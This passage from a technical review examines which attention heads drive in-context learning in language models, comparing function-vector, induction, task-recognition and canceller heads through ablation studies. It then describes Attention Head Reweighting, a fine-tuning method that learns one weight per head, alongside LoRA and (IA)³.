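| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
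| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The tests included only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also works in ordinary prose. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the vector for opposites it did so 67.7% of the time.

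A function vector seems to start a task rather than carry it out. Adding it in late layers has little effect, presumably because too few layers remain to complete the task. Function vectors can also encode likely answers. For example, the vector for turning verbs into the past tense corresponds to high logits for past-tense verbs. But this information alone is usually not enough to reproduce a vector's effect. With no examples in the prompt, the vector for opposites gave 48.2% accuracy, while a substitute built to match its 100 top-scoring tokens gave 4.8%.

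### Comparing the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model they labelled the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores as induction heads and the 2% with the highest FV scores as FV heads.

The two sets hardly overlap. In seven models no head belonged to both, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. However, zero overlap is weak evidence of separation in the smallest models, because each set contains only 2% of a model's heads. That is one of the 48 heads in the smallest Pythia, compared with about 20 heads in the largest. An overlap of 5 to 15% is also more than chance, since two random sets of this size would share about 2% of their members.

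Induction and FV scores are correlated among the top heads. In most models, FV heads rank at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads rank about as high for FV score. So a typical FV head attends to repeated patterns much more than most heads do, though less than the top induction heads.

Induction heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and FV heads are a little deeper. In Olsson and colleagues' models with 24 and 40 layers, most induction heads were in the first half of the network, but in their small models without MLPs, induction heads formed in the last layer. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that FV heads may be deeper because they perform more abstract computation, but they call this speculative.

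To find out which kind matters, they ranked heads by each score and mean-ablated the top 1% to 20%, replacing each head's output with its average over the whole set of tasks. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. In this simple version of the test, removing FV heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. The gap between FV and induction heads narrowed as more heads were ablated.

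That result is hard to interpret because the two scores are correlated. A list of the top induction heads will include some heads that also have high FV scores, and more of them as the list gets longer. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test with what they call exclusion: when ablating one type of head, they skipped any head in the top 2% for the other type's score.

With exclusion, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still lowered it sharply, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The token-loss difference, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though this became less clear as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either kind affected it no more than ablating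 random heads.

FV heads have an advantage in this comparison. Their score comes from their effect on few-shot answers, which is close to what the ablation measures, whereas the induction score comes from attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by computing FV scores on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others. The advantage cannot explain why ablating induction heads did no more harm than ablating random ones. However, heads that score high on both measures are not ablated under exclusion, so the method cannot show which of the two properties makes them useful.

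In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with exclusion on three new models of up to 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer, another grew from four layers to 36 by duplicating some of its layers during training, and the third ran the same block of eight layers twice. In all three, ablating FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more.

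The relative importance of FV heads and induction heads depended on how Kapl and colleagues had built the model. Ablating larger shares of induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the two unusual models than in the ordinary one. When they ablated 9% of heads and tracked the damage along a text, the damage from losing FV heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger only in the two unusual models. Duplication may explain part of this, since ten of the 12 strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from two heads that were already strong when it had four layers.

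### Why induction heads looked more important

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the earlier conclusion mainly to how in-context learning was measured. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a model that can copy will predict token 500 much better than token 50. In a few-shot prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer does not appear in the text, so copying cannot supply it.

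Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this difference by training two billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the same context, so that the model gained nothing from copying. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one head in the other model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, and the other model did so 13.3% of the time. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random left this ability almost intact, at 93.5%.

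The token-loss difference improved sharply during ordinary training but worsened over time in the model that did not learn to copy. The two models were statistically indistinguishable at positions where copying could not predict the token, and their average few-shot accuracy on 34 tasks was similar.

| Type of task | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings, such as plurals (4 tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% |
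| Translating single words (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| World knowledge, such as capitals (11 tasks) | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Rules about letters, such as capitalising (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Classifying passages (3 tasks) | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The collapse in classification matters because many few-shot tasks are classification tasks. In a prompt that labels film reviews, the right label usually appears among the examples. On the sentiment task, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 17.4%. The training method probably explains part of the fall. Among the tokens that counted towards the loss, completing an earlier pair was never correct, so training discouraged repeats, including repeats of correct labels. Six of the model's ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the logit of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The same bias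 probably helped the model when Şahin and colleagues removed every example whose label was the right answer. It then scored 22.1% on average, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. The first two rows of the table are the fairest comparison, since answers to those tasks seldom recur in a prompt and the accuracies barely changed when such examples were removed.

The correlation between induction scores and FV scores also misled earlier researchers. Some ablated induction heads in larger models, saw few-shot accuracy fall, and attributed that accuracy to induction. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same fall until they excluded heads with high FV scores from the ablation.

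Model size also contributed. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, and in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, induction heads and FV heads affected few-shot accuracy about equally. It is unclear why FV heads matter more in larger models, since FV scores show no clear trend with size.

Induction heads still matter when the prompt contains the pattern that a model must continue. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. But even copying does not depend on heads alone. According to *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the MLP in the same layer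 as the best induction head hurt performance on a copying task at least as much as ablating that head.

### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both scores through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads only at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, but no head changed from an FV head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before there were FV heads, so induction may contribute to few-shot accuracy early in training.

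Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about how FV heads relate to induction. The first is that a head learns the simpler induction mechanism, then loses it once the more effective FV mechanism develops. This does not explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. The second is that FV heads combine induction with some further mechanism, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, FV heads with low induction scores should matter less, but ablating them still lowers few-shot accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture and propose testing it by removing induction heads during training and checking whether FV heads still form.

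The experiment by Şahin and colleagues comes close to that test. FV heads did form in the model whose training gave it no incentive to copy, and ablating them lowered few-shot accuracy. In tests where no example had the right answer as its label, the two models also began to improve at similar points in training. FV heads can therefore form without a sudden, strong rise of induction heads. A weaker version of the conjecture could still hold, because some heads in the model without the copying incentive still attended in the induction pattern, and one did so strongly. The main result comes from a single pair of training runs, though two further runs and a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

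The two kinds of head may share a first step. When Şahin and colleagues ablated just the two strongest previous-token heads, few-shot accuracy fell almost to zero in the ordinary model, but more gradually in the model that had not learned to copy. Perhaps a head that reads labels also depends on information about which input each label followed. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a model that learns from examples to add one to every sum. Earlier heads attend to the preceding token and leave information at the "=" sign, and later heads use it to pass on the operation "add one", much as an induction head passes on a token.

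## Do the heads behind in-context learning all do the same job?

A head qualifies as an FV head if its output on correct examples restores the right answer, which it can do in more than one way. In a prompt that labels film reviews, one head might raise the logits of both "Positive" and "Negative", making all other words less likely, while another favours whichever label fits the review. Researchers have since found heads that do each of these jobs, and others that lower the logit of the right answer. However, their studies classify these roles differently and often identify different heads.

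### Knowing the labels and choosing one

In 2023, Pan and colleagues distinguished task recognition, which is knowing which labels are possible, from task learning, which is working out from the examples which label belongs to which input. At the time, researchers were finding that models kept some of their few-shot accuracy even when the labels were scrambled or replaced with arbitrary symbols.

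Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, linked each ability to particular heads in six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They used seven classification datasets and prompts with eight examples. Their scores start from the vectors that convert the final residual stream into logits. Let $u_y$ be the vector for label $y$. The vectors for all the labels in a prompt span a small subspace, which is a plane if there are two labels. For a head that adds the vector $a$ at the final token, let $Pa$ be the part of $a$ that lies in this subspace. The scores for task recognition (TR) and task learning (TL) are

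$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{avg}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert},$$

where $y^*$ is the right label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. Suppose that "Positive" is right and that the two label vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A head that adds 3 units along each of them has a TR score of 4.2 and a TL score of 0, because it supports both labels equally. A head that adds 0.3 along "Positive" and −0.3 along "Negative" has a TR score of only 0.42 but a TL score of 1.41, the highest possible. The TL score ignores the size of the output, so only an ablation can show whether a head with a high score has much influence.

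Yang and colleagues also tried the simpler method of ranking heads by how much they raise the logit of the right label. This mostly picked out TR heads, because heads that strongly raise that logit tend to raise the logits of the wrong labels too.

Removing the top 3% of TR heads from Llama 3 8B, about 30 of its 1,024 heads, cut the share of answers that were among the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Removing the same number of TL heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with one of the prompt's labels but chose the wrong one more often.

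The researchers then scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no relation between text and label to learn. Removing TL heads now made almost no difference, while removing TR heads still hurt performance badly. When the researchers instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as 0 and 1, removing TR heads mattered far less. They take these results as evidence that the two kinds of head are independent. But the second result also suggests that the TR heads are tied to the meaning of the original labels. If they picked up whatever labels a prompt contains, they should have mattered just as much for 0 and 1.

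Yang and colleagues also describe the two jobs geometrically. Adding the output of TR heads turns the residual stream towards the label subspace. Adding the output of TL heads rotates the stream within that subspace towards the right label, without bringing it closer to the subspace. This partly follows from the scores, which select TR heads for writing into the subspace and TL heads for pointing towards the right label within it, so the ablations are more independent evidence.

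Which kind matters more depends on the task. In classification with no examples in the prompt, adding the output of TR heads restored few-shot accuracy, while adding that of TL heads helped less. TL heads worked better for writing a short positive or negative film review, a task with no fixed list of answers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads mainly serve task recognition (TR), since they overlap with TR heads and removing either has a similar effect. Yin and Steinhardt, however, found that ablating induction heads does little harm if heads with high FV scores are left alone. The two results may differ because the studies measured induction differently. Yin and Steinhardt used repeated random tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues scored heads by how much they attend to the labels in a few-shot prompt. FV heads also attend to those labels, so many of the heads that Yang and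 colleagues classed as induction heads may be FV heads.

### Heads that work against the right answer

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for opposing heads in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The label is A if the two digits add up to more than 7, so the right answer is A. Of the two families of rules, one compares the digits with each other or with a threshold, and the other depends on whether their sum is divisible by a certain number.

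For each model and family, Wang selected 20 to 30 heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the example labels. To find out which way each head pushes, Wang used pairs of prompts that ended in the same question but demonstrated different rules. Let $R$ be the log probability of the label that is right under the original rule, minus that of the other label. A head's effect is

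$$d_h = \operatorname{avg}\left[\frac{R_{\text{restored}} - R_{\text{changed}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{changed}}}\right],$$

where $R_{\text{restored}}$ comes from the prompt with the changed rule after the head's direct contribution from the original prompt has replaced its own. Suppose that changing the rule lowers $R$ from 1 to −1. If restoring a head's contribution raises $R$ to −0.8, its effect is 0.2 out of 2, or 0.1. If $R$ drops further, to −1.2, the effect is −0.1. Wang called heads with an effect of at least 0.05 writers and those with −0.05 or less cancellers. Each combination of model and rule family had 8 to 11 writers and 3 to 6 cancellers.

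Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Rules and model | Intact | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Comparison, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Comparison, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Divisibility, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
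| Divisibility, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Divisibility, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

In all six cases, $R$ fell without the writers and rose without the cancellers. In the smallest model on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both left it unchanged, so an experimenter who only removed both groups together would have concluded that these heads do not matter.

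The changes in accuracy are less reliable, because the intact models did little better than guessing between two labels. When Wang used mean ablation instead, removing the writers raised accuracy on the divisibility rules in all three models, though $R$ still moved in the expected direction. Wang also didn't use the procedure of Todd and colleagues to choose the heads. That procedure keeps the sign of a head's effect, so it would miss a head that mostly makes the right answer less likely.

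A head can have a large causal effect and still work against the correct answer. If the vector that such a head adds favours the wrong label, removing the head greatly improves the result. Ranking heads by absolute effect therefore mixes heads that help with heads that hurt. On the comparison rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects when mean-ablated included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers, counted across the three models. On the divisibility rules, they included 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

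A model may keep such heads because they are useful on other tasks. In the smallest model, the heads that acted as cancellers on the comparison rules supported the right answer when the task was to give opposites, and ablating them lowered that answer's logit by 1.56. On country capitals, the same group worked against the right answer again. So whether a head is a canceller depends on the task. A model may also keep these heads because lowering the scores of overconfident predictions can improve its predictions on average, as earlier work on copy suppression found.

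### One concept in several formats

A function vector for antonyms might represent the general idea of opposites, or something narrower, such as answering an open question with an English opposite. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They expressed seven concepts, including opposites and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions.

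They gave each head an FV score and a concept score. For the concept score, they measured how similar the head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, then calculated how well this similarity tracked whether the two prompts shared a concept. For example, a head scores high if its outputs for prompts about opposites are similar across all formats and differ from its outputs for prompts about plurals.

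The heads with the highest FV scores and those with the highest concept scores were in similar layers but were mostly different heads. Depending on the model, the top 20 of each kind shared zero to four heads. A concept's function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Opiełka and colleagues also summed the outputs of the top concept heads to make concept vectors, which varied much less between formats.

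They then tested both vectors on prompts that mixed three examples of opposites with two translations into French. After such a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate "salty" into French and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for opposites.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
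| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Function vectors therefore carry the format of a task along with its content. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and patching did not pick out the concept heads even when the researchers moved outputs between formats. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one already in the prompt. It is unclear whether a model normally uses its concept heads for few-shot tasks. They may detect a concept for the FV heads to act on, or serve as a backup.

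### Three heads that learn what to add

In many few-shot tasks, a model can infer much of the task from the question alone. A prompt that ends in a singer's name suggests an occupation as the answer, even without examples. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with prompts in which every example adds the same number $k$ to its input, so the model cannot infer $k$ from the final input. With five examples, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of these prompts correctly.

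To find the heads that carry $k$, the researchers built a function vector from all 1,024 heads,

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h\, \bar h_k,$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts that add $k$. They added $v_k$ to prompts without examples and trained the coefficients $c_h$, each between 0 and 1, to make the right answer likely. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients pushed most of them to zero. Only 33 heads ended up with a coefficient above 0.2. Simply adding up the outputs of these heads gave 85% accuracy, while the 33 heads with the highest FV scores gave 31%. One likely reason is that the FV score tests each head on its own, whereas the training finds heads that work well together.

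Most of the 33 heads carry little information about $k$. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with averages over all values of $k$, and the vector still gave 79% accuracy. They suspect that many of these heads convey only the format, such as that the answer is a number. Ablating the other three heads in ordinary five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while ablating random sets of three from the 30 had almost no effect.

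The output of each of these three heads varies with $k$ along six main directions. Four encode the last digit of $k$ through waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and two encode its approximate size. The heads get this information mainly from the answers in the examples. Even when the examples add different numbers, the information available to a head at each answer matches the number added in that example.

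### How examples combine

If each example supplies its own information about the task, the model has to combine these pieces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this step, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They masked attention so that the final token could draw only on example $i$ and the question, and recorded the summed output of the FV heads as $v_i$. The function vector of a full prompt with $n$ examples was close to a weighted sum of these vectors:

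$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i.$$

The average cosine similarity between the two sides was at least 0.925, and adding the sum to prompts without examples produced most of the full vector's effect. Some additivity is expected, because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. The close fit is still notable because the researchers fitted only one weight for each position and used it for a whole batch of prompts.

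The weights still depend on how informative the examples are. "Cut → cut" could illustrate either the past tense or copying, while "walk → walked" fits only the past tense. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. These three received 32% of the FV heads' attention to examples when information could not pass between examples, and 61% when it could.

Letting examples draw on each other could improve a function vector by changing where the FV heads attend (through their queries and keys) or what they read there (through their values). The researchers switched each change on separately and measured the resulting vector's accuracy, $F$. Suppose $F$ is 0.40 with neither change, 0.60 with new attention only, 0.45 with new values only and 0.70 with both. New attention then adds 0.20 with the old values and 0.25 with the new ones, an average of 0.225. New values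 add an average of 0.075. In the real experiments, new attention usually helped more, and more consistently, than new values, which sometimes lowered accuracy.

This does not fit easily with a finding from the addition prompts, where the signals from different examples tended to be negatively correlated. Hu and colleagues interpret this as later examples correcting errors in what the heads extract from earlier ones. Such a correction would be a change in values, which was the less reliable route in the experiments on Gemma. However, the correlation alone does not show that the correction causes the better answers.

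### Ranking heads by how unusual their output is

Patching requires prompts with corrupted examples and a separate run for each head. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) uses a method that takes less computation. It averages, over a large body of text, how much a head attends from one kind of token to another and what it reads from each kind. These averages predict the head's output on a text from the tokens it contains, regardless of their order. A head ranks high if its actual output points in a different direction from the prediction.

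Of the 20 highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small, three are induction heads and five copy names in the Mary-and-John circuit. But another five, including the top three, carry information about position, so a high rank does not show that a head helps with in-context learning. Heads can also help despite a low rank. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but several of those rank near the bottom because they always attend one token back, which is predictable.

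For few-shot tasks, Adler and colleagues chose the ten heads whose average output at the final colon differed most from the prediction. They compared these with ten heads chosen by patching, and built function vectors both from the heads' average outputs and from the deviations alone. The table shows Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Heads from patching, average output | Heads from patching, deviation | Heads from deviation, average output | Heads from deviation, deviation |
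|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capitals | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Languages of countries | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Currencies | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Adler and colleagues describe the two ways of choosing heads as comparable, which is fair for the average over tasks but not for individual tasks such as capitals. Only two or three of the ten heads were the same, and those chosen by deviation were in earlier layers. In GPT-J the two methods had four to seven heads in common and worked equally well. The results for opposites and the past tense in Gemma show that two largely different sets of heads can both start a task, so a function vector that works does not show that its heads are the only ones that could start the task.

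### The kind of answer and the answer itself

Although their methods often select different heads, several of these studies find that much of what the heads contribute concerns the kind of answer to give. TR heads promote the set of possible labels, many of the addition heads seem to convey only the format, and a function vector from multiple-choice prompts promotes an opening bracket. In an extreme case, when Adler and colleagues added a deviation vector for capitals in GPT-2 small, the model answered all 120 test questions with a capital city, but almost never the right one.

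Even a vector that specifies the rule needs other heads to apply it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on continuing patterns of the form ABA, where the third item repeats the first. A function vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%, but accuracy fell to 13% when the experimenters also ablated nine heads that retrieve the answer.

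*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also separates heads that store information from heads that retrieve it, and describes the retrieving heads as induction heads that match items of the same class instead of identical tokens. If that is right, something like induction plays a larger part in few-shot tasks than Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest, because a test with repeated random tokens could miss heads that match by class. It is not yet clear whether these retrieving heads are the same as the TL heads that choose between labels, since the studies used different tasks and selected heads differently.

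## How can a model be adapted by learning one weight per head?

Ablation and patching show which heads a model relies on for a task. Attention Head Reweighting (AHR), which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses this specialisation to improve the model. It learns how much weight to give each head, using 10 to 100 labelled examples of a classification task.

### One number for each head

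AHR gives every head $m$ a trainable number $\beta_m$ and multiplies the head's whole output by $1+\beta_m$. An attention layer with $n$ heads then changes the stream from $z$ to

$$z + \sum_{m=1}^{n} (1+\beta_m)\, h_m(z).$$

A value of 1 doubles a head's contribution, −0.5 halves it, −1 switches the head off, and anything lower reverses its sign. Everything else in the model stays frozen. The procedure is short:

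1. Set every $\beta_m$ to zero, so that training starts from exactly the original model.
2. Run the model on a prompt built from the training examples, and compute the loss on its answers plus a penalty on the size of the weights.
3. Compute the gradient of this loss for the $\beta_m$ alone, and move them a small step downhill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Multiply each head's block of the output matrix, $W_O^{(m)}$, by $1+\beta_m$.

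The last step works because the head weight is a plain factor, which can move from the output to the matrix:

$$(1+\beta_m)\, A_m z W_V^{(m)} W_O^{(m)} = A_m z W_V^{(m)} \left[(1+\beta_m)\, W_O^{(m)}\right].$$

The adapted model therefore has the same size and speed as the original. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads, the learned weights for one task take up about two kilobytes, so a user could store many sets and load the right one for each task.

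### A model with two heads

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and the model labels a film review Positive if the first is larger than the second. The score $s$ is the first coordinate minus the second. Before the attention layer, the stream is (0.2, 0.5). Head A adds (0.6, 0.1) and head B adds (0.1, 0.4), which brings the stream to (0.9, 1.0). The score is −0.1, so the label is Negative.

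If $\beta_A$ is 0.5, head A adds (0.9, 0.15) instead. The stream becomes (1.2, 1.05), the score rises to +0.15 and the label changes to Positive. For any pair of weights, the score is

$$s = -0.1 + 0.5\,\beta_A - 0.3\,\beta_B.$$

Head A favours Positive by 0.5 and head B favours Negative by 0.3, so turning A up or B down raises the score $s$ towards Positive. Training does both. Suppose Positive is the right label and its probability is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The model initially gives it a probability of 47.5%, and the slope of the loss is −0.26 for $\beta_A$ and +0.16 for $\beta_B$. One step with a learning rate of 1 sets the weights to 0.26 and −0.16. This raises the score to about 0.08, which changes the predicted label to Positive.

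This example ignores later layers. In a real model, their outputs change when the stream is altered, so the score is no longer a simple sum, but the gradient accounts for those changes.

### Training on prompts that contain examples

Oikarinen and colleagues train the weights by in-context fine-tuning, on prompts that contain ten solved examples. Such a prompt consists of an instruction $c$, for example to classify a web address as Legitimate or Phishing, followed by ten inputs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The loss covers every label in the prompt:

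$$L(\beta) = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p_\beta\left(y_i \mid c,\, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1},\, x_i\right) + \lambda R(\beta).$$

Each label is the right answer to its own question and an example for the questions after it. The first label trains the model to answer with no examples, and the tenth trains it to answer with nine. The attention mask prevents each prediction from using its own answer or anything after it. *You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this saves a lot of computation. Training on the same ten predictions separately would mean processing prompts with one, two and so on up to ten examples, 55 in all.

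Earlier versions of the idea aimed to make a model better at learning unseen tasks from a prompt. *MetaICL* (2021) trained a model on many tasks, with a loss only on the last answer in each prompt. Later work by He and colleagues had the same aim, but extended the loss to every answer and trained on 30 datasets. AHR instead trains on the one task it is meant for. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) also trained on the target task, but updated all of the model's parameters. It included examples in the prompt at test time as well as in training. The table shows the average accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

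| Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one example at a time | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| In-context learning, no training | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 68.7% | 78.7% |

When Bornschein and colleagues used LoRA to train only a small set of added parameters, in-context fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracies, 67.6% and 78.9%. So the prompt format brings a large gain whichever parameters are trained, and a comparison between AHR and another method is fair only if both use that format. The number of examples in the prompt mattered less. On eight of the tasks, most of the gain came from the first example, and accuracy levelled off after about five.

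The last term of the loss, $\lambda R(\beta)$, keeps the weights close to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues tried an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty, which is based on their squares. With L1, a weight leaves zero only if the slope of the loss is steeper than $\lambda$. In the two-head example, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 would let $\beta_A$, whose slope is 0.26, grow but hold $\beta_B$ at zero. L1 therefore tends to change a few heads, while L2 changes many heads slightly. On film reviews with Llama-3.2-3B, the two penalties differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points for every training set from 10 to 100 examples.

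### Choosing the settings without extra data

AHR users still have to choose the learning rate, the number of steps and $\lambda$. They usually try several combinations and test each on a large set of held-out examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that a method tuned this way does not learn from only a few examples, since the held-out examples could have been used for training.

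Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the problem with cross-validation, which uses only the training examples. It splits them into $K$ equal groups, or folds. For a combination of settings $a$, it calculates

$$\text{CV}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{loss on fold } k \text{ after training with } a \text{ on the other folds}.$$

With ten examples and five folds, for instance, the model trains on eight examples and is tested on the other two, and this is repeated five times so that each example is used for testing once. The final training run uses the combination with the lowest average loss and all ten examples.

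Such small tests are noisy. With ten examples, one changed answer moves accuracy by ten percentage points. Perez and colleagues found that choosing between prompts by cross-validation on five examples closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. When they chose the settings of a few-shot fine-tuning method without held-out examples, its performance fell by 2 to 10% across eight tasks.

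In-context fine-tuning may be less sensitive to this problem. With 30 examples, Bornschein and colleagues chose settings separately for each task and reached 68.8% with Gemma 2 9B. One fixed combination for all tasks gave 69.1%, although they had used test data to find it. They also think cross-validation takes too much compute for fine-tuning, because every combination needs $K$ training runs. They instead use prequential evaluation, which tests the model on each example in turn before training on it, so one run produces both a score for the settings and a finished model.

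### What LoRA and (IA)³ change instead

Oikarinen and colleagues compare AHR with three methods of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest. The best known is LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed adding the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

$$W' = W + PQ.$$

If $W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $P$ is $d \times r$ and $Q$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small, sometimes 1. Either $P$ or $Q$ starts at zero, so LoRA, like AHR, begins from the original model. After training, the product $PQ$ can be merged into $W$. LoRA can change which tokens a head attends to when applied to $W_Q$, and what information the head takes from those tokens when applied to $W_V$.

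*AdaLoRA* (2023) spreads the available rank unevenly over the network. It uses the update $W + P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries each scale one column of $P$ and the matching row of $Q$. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024), training usually starts with about 1.5 times the intended total rank. AdaLoRA then zeroes the entries of $\Lambda$ that matter least to the loss until the total rank reaches its target. It keeps the corresponding columns and rows so that a zeroed entry can become nonzero again. Each entry of $\Lambda$ resembles a head weight, except that the column and row it scales are also being learned.

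(IA)³ comes closer to AHR because it only rescales what the model already computes. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, multiply every coordinate of the keys and values by its own learned factor. For one head,

$$h(z) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(zW_Q)(\ell_k \odot zW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)(\ell_v \odot zW_V)\,W_O,$$

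where $\odot$ stands for multiplying coordinate by coordinate. A third vector of factors rescales the intermediate result inside each MLP. All factors start at 1. The factors on the keys can shift a head's attention from one token to another, which a head's own weight in AHR cannot do.

The table counts the parameters that each method trains in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and about 1.2 billion parameters.

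| Method | Trained in each layer | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHR | One factor for each of 32 heads | 32 | 512 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | Two vectors each for $W_Q$ (2,048 + 2,048) and $W_V$ (2,048 + 512) | 6,656 | 106,496 |
| (IA)³ | Factors for keys (512), values (512) and the MLP (8,192) | 9,216 | 147,456 |

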